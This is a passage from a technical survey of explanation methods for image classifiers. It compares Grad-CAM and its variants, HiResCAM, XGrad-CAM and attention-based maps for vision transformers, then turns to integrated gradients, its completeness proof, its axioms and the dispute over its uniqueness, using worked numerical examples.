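If the active cells all have an activation of 1, this gives the three maps weights of 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50, which are much closer together. But Lerma and Lucas found that the second term in the denominator is usually small in real networks. For one picture in VGG-16, the coefficients lay between about 0.48 and 0.53. When the term is small, Grad-CAM++ is almost the same as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed before averaging, and it does little to correct for footprint. Lerma and Lucas also show that the derivation treats the coefficients as constants, although they depend on the activations. When the denominator is near zero, the coefficient becomes very large, and the largest they found exceeded 500,000.

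Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, argue that gradients can vanish or mislead, and show an example in which the feature map with the highest Grad-CAM weight raised the class score least. Score-CAM enlarges each feature map, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the picture by it, so only the regions where the map is active stay visible. The map's weight depends on the class score for this masked picture minus the score for a baseline picture. The paper describes the softmax inconsistently. The text uses class probabilities, but the printed algorithm applies a softmax across the scores of the different masks. The printed algorithm makes every weight positive, so no feature map can count against the class.

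Ablation-CAM (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) sets each feature map to zero in turn and uses the resulting drop in the class score as that map's weight. In the example with the cat and the dog, the weights would be 6 and −4, compared with 4 and −2 for CAM. The drop already reflects the size of the activations, so multiplying the activations by this weight counts their size twice. Both methods need one run of the network per feature map, or 512 runs for VGG's last convolutional layer. According to Cai (2025) in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, they typically take hundreds of times as much computation as the gradient methods.

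LayerCAM gives every location its own weight, namely the gradient there if it is positive and zero otherwise:

L(p) = ReLU( Σₖ ReLU(∂S/∂Aₖ(p)) · Aₖ(p) )

*LayerCAM*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, uses this to get usable maps from earlier layers, which have finer grids, and merges the maps from several layers into one. They wanted to locate objects precisely. For the cat, LayerCAM would ignore the second feature map, so the bottom-left location would get 2 instead of 1. Evidence against the class can't reduce a location's value, even where the network's calculation subtracts it. Cai criticises LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ for confusing the ability to locate an object with the ability to explain a decision, and this example supports the criticism.

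### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and represents each one as a token, a list of numbers. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a picture of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 tokens. The later layers have these tokens instead of convolutional feature maps, and attention layers update each token with information from the others. Many models add a class token that belongs to no patch, and their final layer computes the class scores from it.

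To apply Grad-CAM, a programmer drops the class token and arranges the other 196 in a 14 × 14 grid, in the order of their patches. The first number of every token forms one feature map, the second number forms another, and so on. The remaining steps are the same as before. If the scores depend only on the class token, the patch tokens that leave the last attention layer have no effect on them, so their gradients are all zero. The programmer then has to use the tokens from before that layer.

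Another approach uses attention maps, which record how much each token draws on every other token. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, examine the most influential version, Generic Attention-model Explainability (GAE). At each layer, GAE multiplies the attention map by its positive gradients, averages the result over the attention heads, and adds an identity matrix to represent the connections that carry each token forward unchanged. It then multiplies the matrices of all the layers together. In the product, the row for the class token contains one number per patch, and these numbers can again be arranged in a grid.

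Cui and Fan object that this procedure keeps only the attention step and ignores the network's other operations. They also point out that after the first layer the class token already contains information from the patches, and that it is difficult to divide the class token's share of the output among them. Grad-CAM on a grid of tokens has the same problem, because dropping the class token also drops the patch information it contains.

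### Resolution and receptive fields

A Grad-CAM map has one independent value for each location in its layer. VGG's last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 locations, which gives 196 values for an image of 50,176 pixels. ResNet's has 7 × 7, which gives 49. The red patches have smooth edges because the map is interpolated to the size of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps missed the thin frames of bicycles and suspected that the coarse grid was the cause. Zhou and colleagues removed layers from GoogLeNet, another classifier, to enlarge its final grid from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14. The modified network located objects more accurately but classified them less accurately.

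A finer grid would not remove all the uncertainty about position, because each activation depends on a patch of the picture, its receptive field, that is much wider than a cell. The width follows from the architecture. VGG-16 has groups of two, two, three, three and three convolutional layers, separated by max-pooling. The spacing between neighbouring locations is 1 pixel in the first group and then 2, 4, 8 and 16. Each 3 × 3 filter widens the receptive field by twice the current spacing, and each pooling layer widens it by the spacing once:

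1 + (4 + 1) + (8 + 2) + (24 + 4) + (48 + 8) + 96 = 196

One location in the last convolutional layer depends on a square 196 pixels wide, in a picture 224 pixels wide. The heat map assigns all the credit to an area about 16 pixels wide near the centre of that square. Pixels near the centre usually have more influence, since more paths through the network connect them to the activation, but Grad-CAM doesn't measure that influence. A red patch on a sofa could therefore be due to the cat next to it.

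The earlier fourth group of layers would give a 28 × 28 grid and receptive fields of 92 pixels, but its filters are less specific to a class. Receptive fields are wider still in a vision transformer, where a token can receive information from every patch in the picture from the first attention layer onwards.

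## What Grad-CAM loses by averaging the gradient

Grad-CAM multiplies every activation in a feature map by the same number, the average of the gradient over that map. Without the averaging, it would multiply each activation by its own derivative, which is gradient × input moved to a hidden layer. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed this simpler product and called it HiResCAM. If gₖ(p) is the derivative of the class score with respect to the activation Aₖ(p), the two maps before the final ReLU are

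Grad-CAM: Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(p), where αₖ is the average of gₖ over all locations

HiResCAM: Σₖ gₖ(p) · Aₖ(p)

Averaging the gradient doesn't change the map if the derivative is constant across each feature map. If the derivative varies, Grad-CAM can attribute the output to the wrong locations.

### A map that is hottest in the wrong place

Suppose a network ends with a single 2 × 2 feature map followed by a linear layer that has a separate weight for each location and no bias.

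| Location | Activation | Weight | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 4 | −1 | −4 | 2 |

The class score is 2·3 + 4·(−1) = 2. The layer is linear, so the derivative at each location is the weight there, and the average derivative is (3 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by 0.5, so its map is highest at the bottom right, where the activation is 4. But that activation lowers the class score, and setting it to zero raises the score from 2 to 6. Setting the top-left activation to zero instead lowers the score to −4.

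With one feature map, Grad-CAM can only reproduce that map's pattern, or reverse its signs if the average derivative is negative. Draelos and Carin point out that in a real network, the same is true of each feature map's contribution to the sum. The errors from hundreds of feature maps may then cancel or add up.

The average also includes derivatives at locations where the activation is zero. If the two zero weights in the example change to −2, the score is still 2 and the contributions are still 6, 0, 0 and −4, because the activations there are 0. However, the average derivative falls to −0.5 and the Grad-CAM values become −1, 0, 0 and −2. The final ReLU sets them all to zero, so the heat map is blank even though the top-left location still adds 6 to the score.

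Grad-CAM can give its highest value to a location that has no effect on the score. With the original weights, raising the top-right activation from 0 to 5 leaves the score at 2, because the weight there is 0. Grad-CAM still gives this location 2.5. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) describes such errors as violations of the dummy axiom, which requires that a feature with no effect on the output get no credit. To fix them, it proposes applying integrated gradients to the feature maps instead of the pixels.

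### How far the totals differ

The HiResCAM values in the table add up to 2, which is the class score, while the Grad-CAM values add up to 3. A general formula for this gap follows from the two definitions. For one feature map with Z locations, the HiResCAM values add up to Z times the average of gₖ·Aₖ. The Grad-CAM values add up to Z times the average of gₖ times the average of Aₖ. The difference between the totals is therefore

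Z · [ average of (gₖ · Aₖ) − (average of gₖ) · (average of Aₖ) ]

The expression in brackets is the spatial covariance of gradient and activation. It is positive if the feature map tends to be most active where the derivative is high, and negative if it tends to be most active where the derivative is low. In the example, the average product is 0.5 and the product of the averages is 0.5 · 1.5 = 0.75, so the covariance is −0.25. Four times this is −1, which equals the gap 2 − 3. With several feature maps, the total gap is the sum of the gaps for each map.

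When the covariance is zero, the two maps have the same total but can still differ at individual positions. If all four activations are 2 and the weights are 3, 0, 0 and −1, HiResCAM gives 6, 0, 0 and −2, while Grad-CAM gives 1 everywhere. Both maps add up to 4, but Grad-CAM's does not show where the evidence was.

In *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) introduced XGrad-CAM, a variant that closes the gap between the totals and keeps a single weight per feature map. They objected that Selvaraju and colleagues had not explained why the weight should be a plain average, and derived their own weights from two requirements. The first, conservation, is that the values in the map add up to the class score. The second, which they call sensitivity although it concerns contribution, is that the values due to each feature map add up to the drop in the score when that feature map is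 set to zero.

Fu and colleagues then looked for the weights that minimise the total error in both requirements. For a ReLU network, they prove that the score equals the sum of the products gₖ(p) · Aₖ(p) plus a term from the biases in later layers, as Srinivas and Fleuret had shown for pixels. Substituting this sum for the score leaves two terms that don't depend on the weights. One is the bias term, and the other comes from how removing one feature map changes the contributions of the other maps and the biases. They measured both terms on 1,000 pictures and found them small on average at the last convolutional layer of five networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-101, but large in earlier layers.

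Without these terms, both errors are zero if each feature map's Grad-CAM total equals its HiResCAM total:

αₖ · Σₚ Aₖ(p) = Σₚ gₖ(p) · Aₖ(p)

Dividing by the sum of the activations gives the XGrad-CAM weight:

αₖ = Σₚ gₖ(p) · Aₖ(p) / Σₚ Aₖ(p)

This is still an average of the gradient, but strongly active locations count for more. In the 2 × 2 example, the weight is (6 − 4)/6 = 1/3, and the map is 2/3, 0, 0 and 4/3. Its values add up to 2, the class score, as conservation requires. The largest value is still at the bottom right, because a single weight can't be positive at one location and negative at another.

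For VGG-16 on the ImageNet validation pictures, the Grad-CAM values differed from the class score by an average of 30.3% of its size, and the XGrad-CAM values by 5.1%. XGrad-CAM has no covariance gap, so its error comes entirely from the biases. Grad-CAM's covariance gap must therefore average between about 25% and 35% of the class score, depending on how often the two errors have the same sign.

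Correcting the totals had less effect on which pixels the map highlighted. When Fu and colleagues masked the fifth of each picture that the map scored highest, the probability of the class fell by an average of 49.1% with XGrad-CAM and 46.9% with Grad-CAM.

### The argument for HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin start from the view that an explanation should show the locations a network used for a prediction, even if these lie outside the object. If a classifier recognises trains by the tracks, the map should mark the tracks.

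They then consider a network whose last convolutional layer feeds directly into one fully connected layer. The class score is a sum over all feature maps and locations, plus a bias:

S = b + Σₖ Σₚ wₖ(p) · Aₖ(p)

The derivative of this score with respect to Aₖ(p) is the weight wₖ(p). The HiResCAM value at location p is therefore

H(p) = Σₖ wₖ(p) · Aₖ(p)

These are the terms that location p adds to the class score, so the values of H and the bias add up to S. A positive value means that the location raised the score compared with activations of zero. A location whose weights are all zero gets a value of zero. Grad-CAM replaces the weights with their averages, which the network doesn't use to compute the score, so these properties aren't guaranteed for Grad-CAM.

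The proof is sound, but few common networks both meet its condition and produce different maps under the two methods. VGG has three fully connected layers, so it doesn't meet the condition. ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet (another widely used classifier) do meet it, but they average each feature map before the final layer, which makes Grad-CAM and HiResCAM identical. In a network with one fully connected layer and no such pooling, the methods differ and only HiResCAM has the guarantee.

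Draelos and Carin had to build networks of this kind for their main comparison. They took the convolutional layers of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, added a new convolutional layer with 512 filters and one fully connected layer, and trained the resulting networks on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 object classes. They acknowledge that HiResCAM has no guarantee either for networks that don't meet the condition. In those networks, it has the same weaknesses as gradient × input and assigns zero to an activation once the score has saturated.

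Draelos and Carin measured the L2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) between each map and the locations that the network used. For Grad-CAM, the average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes on the ResNet variant, and from 0.70 for potted plants to 2.80 for aeroplanes on the DenseNet variant. The distance for HiResCAM was 0 for every class by definition, because the HiResCAM map served as the correct answer. Averaging therefore changed the trained networks' maps in every class, but the distances don't measure whether the changes would mislead a reader.

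In examples from a network for chest CT scans, HiResCAM marked the lungs for two lung abnormalities, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might conclude that the network had used the wrong organ. Draelos and Carin chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is.

Grad-CAM did slightly better at outlining objects. The test kept the part of each map above a threshold, chosen separately to suit each method, class and network. The score is the overlap between this part and the area inside a hand-drawn outline of the object, as a percentage of the total area they cover together.

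| Network | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 variant | 29.4 | 28.9 |
| ResNet-34 variant | 31.8 | 29.1 |

Draelos and Carin argue that such scores can't show which method is more faithful, since a faithful map of a classifier that relies on the background should overlap poorly with the object. They take HiResCAM's low scores as a sign that their networks relied partly on backgrounds and other objects. But they also note that classifiers tend to focus on small, distinctive parts of objects, which would lower the scores too.

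They also asked 42 crowd workers, who didn't know which method had produced which map, to compare the two maps for 250 pairs of a picture and a class. Five workers answered each of three questions about every pair. The workers more often judged the Grad-CAM patch to be bigger for 16 of the 20 classes, smoother or rounder for all 20, and more focused on the object for 18. For sofas, 80% of the answers rated Grad-CAM as more focused and 13% chose HiResCAM. So in these networks, averaging the gradient made the maps more plausible but less faithful.

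### Heat where the network cannot see

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested CAM-based methods on networks in which part of the image can't affect the output. Any highlighting in that part of the heatmap is an error, whatever the network has learned.

They first prove a theorem about a small untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with V filters, a ReLU, a max-pooling layer and one linear layer. The weights that connect the linear layer to the lower half of the feature maps are zero, so the network makes no use of the lower half of the picture, apart from a narrow strip at the border. All the other weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². Let Z be the number of locations before pooling and Z′ the number after it. If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at any location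 is at least

((V − 20)/√V) · √(Z′/(16π)) · (τ²/Z) · ‖m‖

Here ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the patch under the filter, so the bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the lower half.

The proof starts from the weights αₖ. Each one is a sum of Z′/2 random numbers divided by Z, so it is as likely to be negative as positive. If the filters are fixed, the weighted sum of the feature maps at location p is a normal variable with a mean of zero and the standard deviation

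s = (τ/Z) · √( (Z′/2) · Σₖ Aₖ(p)² )

Grad-CAM's ReLU replaces the negative outcomes with zero, which leaves an average of s/√(2π). This average is positive wherever at least one filter is active. The rest of the proof bounds the sum of squares from below, which requires more than 20 filters.

Without the ReLU, the expected value would be zero everywhere, so the theorem does not show that Grad-CAM favours the hidden half. The formula for s is the same in both halves, so the heat at a location doesn't depend on whether the network can use that location. HiResCAM would give exactly zero wherever the weights are zero. Training could in principle correct this problem in Grad-CAM, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues also tested a trained network.

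They removed VGG-16's last max-pooling layer, which left a final grid of 14 × 14 locations. In the first fully connected layer, they fixed the weights for the lower nine rows of this grid at zero. The five remaining rows still depend on much of the picture because their receptive fields are large. Those in the fifth row are centred about 72 pixels from the top and extend another 98 pixels down, to pixel row 170. Only the last 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the picture, can't affect the output.

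After training on ImageNet, the masked network ranked the correct label among its top five for 87.0% of the validation pictures, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the mask. It ranked the correct label first for 66.5%, compared with 71.5%. The masked network therefore classified pictures reasonably well, probably because the main object is usually near the centre of ImageNet pictures.

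Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of test pictures, each with one picture for each of 100 kinds of animal. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to 54 rows from the bottom of another photograph of the same kind of animal, which left a visible seam. For STACK-GEN, they prompted an image generator for photographs of one animal stacked on another of the same kind, and cropped the results so that one animal was mostly in the unseen zone.

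They measured the heat in the unseen zone by dividing the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared values) of that part of the map by the L2 norm of the whole map, then multiplying by 100. These figures are therefore not percentages of the total heat. A map with the same value everywhere would score 49.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
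| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Opti-CAM searches for the weights that give the highest class score when the resulting map masks the picture. Eigen-CAM takes its weights from the main pattern of variation in the feature maps, regardless of the class. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which don't use gradients either, also highlight the unseen zone. All seven failing methods multiply each feature map by a single weight, so the problem remains whether the gradient is replaced with another measure of importance or averaged more carefully, as in XGrad-CAM.

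The scores varied widely between pictures, with a standard deviation of 13.4 for Grad-CAM on STACK-MIX. The test is also demanding because each picture has an animal of the same kind in both zones, so filters that respond to the visible animal probably respond to the hidden one too. Ordinary pictures might produce less heat in the unseen zone, and ordinary networks don't have nine rows of zero weights. The study shows that the error can occur in a realistic classifier, but not how large it usually is.

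### Grid cells and parts of the picture

HiResCAM scores perfectly in this test because the derivative in its formula is zero in the lower nine rows of the grid. However, Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that it also leaves too much of the picture blank. After enlargement, its map is always zero from pixel row 89 down, which is 61% of the picture, although only 24% is unseen. The pixels in rows 89 to 170 can still affect the class score through the receptive fields of the upper grid cells.

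The guarantee for HiResCAM therefore applies to grid cells, not to the pixels beneath them. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) describes Grad-CAM at the last layer as explaining only a fraction of the network and treating all the convolutional layers as a preprocessing step. HiResCAM has the same limitation at that layer. Its result for a cell is exact if the condition holds, but the cell's activation may come from anywhere in its wide receptive field.

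Despite its name, HiResCAM (High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping) has a grid no finer than Grad-CAM's. Both maps need enlarging, and Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* that enlarging a grid of 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 cells introduces artefacts and obscures fine detail.

In the masked network, the bottom 54 rows of pixels can't affect the class score through any cell, so Grad-CAM's heat there is wrong whether we read the map as marking cells or pixels. That distinction complicates the comparison for rows 89 to 170, where Grad-CAM may mark pixels that affected the score, but for the wrong reason.

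### Networks in which averaging changes nothing

Averaging the gradient loses nothing if global average pooling comes immediately after the chosen layer, as it does in the networks built for CAM. The derivative is then constant over each feature map, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map. This remains true if several non-linear layers follow the pooling, although the map's values may no longer add up to the class score.

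Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026) illustrate this case in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*. They turned malicious programs into images and trained a small classifier, MobileNetV2, to recognise 17 families of malware. Their Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps, which had values between 0 and 1, differed by 4 × 10⁻⁸ on average and 3 × 10⁻⁷ at most. They judged the difference negligible and used only Grad-CAM for the rest of their measurements.

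Bhavikatti and Stamp attribute the agreement to the small final grid (7 × 7), citing the HiResCAM paper. But Draelos and Carin prove that the maps coincide because of the pooling, and the 2 × 2 example shows that they can disagree on an even smaller grid. The malware classifier applies global average pooling directly after its last convolutional layer, so the two maps must be identical apart from rounding errors, which are about this size in 32-bit arithmetic. The result is correct for that classifier, but it does not show that the maps agree in networks without the pooling or at earlier layers of the same network.

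HiResCAM is as fast as Grad-CAM, so speed is not a reason to prefer Grad-CAM in those cases. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, recommends Grad-CAM-style methods for a first diagnosis because they are convenient and fast, needing only one backward pass. HiResCAM uses the gradient from the same pass and omits the averaging step.

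## Integrated gradients: definition, completeness and the claim of uniqueness

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM assign credit to the grid cells of a hidden layer, not to pixels. Integrated gradients follows the gradient back to the pixels, as gradient × input does, but averages it over many pictures between a baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the method with axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have, because they had found no experiment that could show whether an attribution is right. For example, if altering the top-ranked pixels lowers the score, the map may have ranked the right pixels highest, or the altered picture may be unlike any in the network's training data.

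### The formula

For a class score S, an input x and a baseline x′, pixel i receives the attribution

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

The first factor is the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. The expression x′ + α(x − x′) is a picture on the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). With a black baseline, α = 0.3 gives the input at 30% brightness. The integral is the average of the derivative with respect to the pixel over all these pictures, so the attribution is the pixel's total change times that average derivative.

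Averaging helps when a score has saturated. The function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, and so is gradient × input. On the line from 0 to 2, the derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Its average is 1/2, and integrated gradients gives 2 · 1/2 = 1. In the two-input example of saturation from Shrikumar and colleagues, each input gets 1/2.

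### Why the attributions add up

Completeness is the property that the attributions sum to S(x) − S(x′). To prove it, let g(α) be the score of the picture at position α on the line:

g(α) = S( x′ + α(x − x′) )

As α grows, pixel i changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. By the chain rule, the score therefore changes at the rate

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂S/∂xᵢ( x′ + α(x − x′) )

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0), which is S(x) − S(x′). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the sum of the attributions, which therefore equals S(x) − S(x′).

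This proof has to allow for networks with ReLUs, which have no derivative at their kinks. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that the score is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this isn't enough. Cantor's staircase is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 1. They prove completeness under the stronger conditions that the score's steepness has an upper limit and that the score is differentiable at almost every point of the line itself.

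The output max(x₁, x₂) fails the second condition on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because x₁ = x₂ all along it and the partial derivatives don't exist where the two are equal. A program will still return attributions, but they depend on how it computes the maximum. If it takes the ReLU's derivative at zero to be 0, it attributes the whole output to x₂ when it computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and to x₁ when it uses ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. Real pictures can produce such ties, because neighbouring activations in an early layer are equal wherever the picture is evenly coloured, and with a black baseline they stay equal along the whole line.

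Completeness lets a user read attributions as shares of the output, provided the baseline's output is close to zero. For one molecule, Sundararajan and colleagues report that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of a network's prediction and all other pairs −3%. They recommend checking the baseline's output, and found that it was near zero for black images. The outputs they explained were between 0 and 1, but a class score before the softmax has no natural zero, because adding the same constant to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

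Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the pixels. In the four-pixel network, which has no biases, integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the same attributions as gradient × input. So the second pixel still gets 3 points, although removing it would raise the score by 6.

### Computing the integral

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced pictures:

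aᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂S/∂xᵢ( x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) ), for k = 1, …, m

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. For the saturating function f, five steps evaluate the derivative at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, giving 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The estimate is therefore 2 · 2/5 = 0.8, while the exact answer is 1. The estimate improves to 0.96 with 25 steps and 0.99 with 101.

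Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%. For a highly non-linear translation network, they used 100 to 1,000. They advise users to compare the sum of the attributions with S(x) − S(x′) and to add steps if the two differ. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that this completeness gap equals the numerical integration error, and presents a type of graph network that allows the integral to be computed exactly, apart from rounding.

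The gap is a net error, though, and errors in different pixels can cancel. Take the score f(x₁) − f(x₂) with both inputs at 2 and a baseline of zeros. The exact attributions are 1 and −1, while five steps give 0.8 and −0.8. Both pairs add up to the correct total of 0, so the gap is zero even though each attribution is off by 20%. A small gap therefore doesn't guarantee accurate attributions, although a large one does show that the program took too few steps. Doubling the number of steps and comparing the two maps is a safer test.

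### The axioms, and the methods that break them

Sensitivity(a) applies when the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs. The feature must then receive a non-zero attribution. The gradient breaks this axiom for f at x = 2. Guided backpropagation breaks it for the network

ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

With x₁ = 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. But x₂ gets an attribution of 0 from guided backpropagation, which discards the negative signal that travels back to it. Integrated gradients gives it −1. In general, integrated gradients satisfies the axiom because a feature equal to its baseline value gets 0, so the one feature that differs gets the whole change in the output.

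Sensitivity(b), the dummy axiom, requires that a feature with no effect on the output get no credit. Grad-CAM violated it in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' masked VGG-16. Integrated gradients would give zero to the rows of pixels that network cannot see, because the output's derivatives with respect to those pixels are zero at every point on the line from the baseline to the input. Sarpong and Commey add that layer-wise relevance propagation can also violate the axiom under some of its rules.

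Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for two networks that have the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues test it by rewriting the network above as

ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

The two versions differ internally only when x₁ is below 1, and then both outputs are 0. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both outputs are 1. The final ReLU is active only on the second half of the line from the baseline to the input, so integrated gradients gives 3 · 1/2 = 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both versions.

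DeepLIFT's Rescale rule replaces each ReLU's derivative with the ratio of the change in its output from the baseline to the change in its input. In the original version, the final ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1/2 and DeepLIFT also gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5. In the rewritten version, the final ReLU has a ratio of 1, but the ReLU applied to x₁ − 1 has a ratio of 2/3, so the attributions are 2 and −1. The chain rule holds for derivatives however a programmer splits a function into steps, but it generally fails for ratios of finite changes when there are several inputs. Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as implementation-invariant, which this example contradicts.

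Linearity requires that when a network is a weighted sum of other networks, such as an ensemble that averages two classifiers, its attributions are the same weighted sum of their attributions. Grad-CAM's final ReLU breaks this axiom. In the earlier example with a cat and a dog, the map for the cat score was 4, 0, 1, 0, and the map for the negated cat score was 0, 1, 0, 2. The two scores always sum to zero, so under a linear method the maps would also sum to zero.

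Symmetry preservation applies to two features that can be swapped without ever changing the output, such as x₁ and x₂ in a function of x₁ + x₂. If they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal attributions. Equal attributions can also hint that a network treats two features as interchangeable. In one chemistry network, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that atoms with different neighbours had identical attributions. They traced this to an architectural flaw that made all atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contribute identically.

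### Other paths and the Aumann–Shapley rule

The straight line is only one route from the baseline to the input. Let γ(t) be any route, with γᵢ(t) the value of feature i at time t. The corresponding path method gives the feature

aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ( γ(t) ) · γᵢ′(t) dt

where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which the feature is changing. The proof of completeness works for every such route, because the total depends only on the end points. The shares do depend on the route. For the output x₁ · x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), Lerma and Lucas draw the route inside a unit square: x₁ gets the area below it and x₂ the area above. The diagonal gives 1/2 to each. A route that raises x₁ first and then x₂ runs along the bottom and right edges and gives 0 and 1, which breaks symmetry preservation.

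The formula for integrated gradients comes from economics, where it is called the Aumann–Shapley method, after a 1974 book. In that setting, S is the cost of a joint project, xᵢ is the amount that participant i demands, and the baseline is zero demand. All demands grow from zero in fixed proportions, and each participant pays the current marginal cost of every unit they add. If the cost depends only on total demand, each participant therefore pays in proportion to their demand.

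*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) gives axioms under which the path formula is the only possible attribution rule for a given smooth path. This leaves open which path to choose.

### The contrast with Shapley values

The Shapley value, another rule for sharing costs, switches features one at a time from their baseline values to their input values and credits each with the resulting change in the output. It then averages these credits over all possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two rules on the output min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is always smaller than x₂, so the derivative is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and integrated gradients gives (1, 0). In the Shapley calculation, switching the first feature changes nothing and switching the second raises the output to 1, whichever order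 is used. Averaging the two orders gives (1/2, 1/2).

They call a preference between these answers somewhat subjective. One can argue that x₁ alone limits the output, since small changes in x₂ have no effect, or that both inputs matter, since setting either to zero makes the output zero.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prefer integrated gradients to the Shapley value on another example, x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂ with both inputs at 2. The Shapley value divides the output equally, which they consider naive given the function's structure. Integrated gradients gives 100/101 of the output to x₁, in proportion to the exponents. Their argument is good if the question is which input drives the growth of the output, but weak if it is what happens when an input is missing.

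Integrated gradients' attributions for the minimum are also unstable near a tie. All the credit goes to x₁ at (1, 1.01) and to x₂ at (1.01, 1), while the Shapley value stays at (1/2, 1/2). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, prove that the kinks of ReLU and max functions can make attributions change arbitrarily fast with the input. If the gradient changes smoothly, their rate of change is limited.

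For images, integrated gradients takes much less computation than the Shapley calculation, which is a strong reason to prefer it. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be ordered in 10,000 factorial ways. Sampling a few orders doesn't help much, because each takes 10,000 runs of the network. The Shapley calculation also uses images in which some pixels have their real values and others are black. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that these images could distort the result because they are unlike anything in the training data.

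### The claim of uniqueness and two counterexamples

Citing a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods always satisfy implementation invariance, Sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness. They then claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can satisfy the same axioms, so their uniqueness claim covered only methods that use a single path.

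Lundstrom and colleagues found that Friedman's theorem doesn't cover neural networks. The theorem applies to costs that never fall when a demand rises, but a class score can fall when a pixel brightens. It also requires that cost shares are never negative, while attributions can be. Finally, it considers only monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction.

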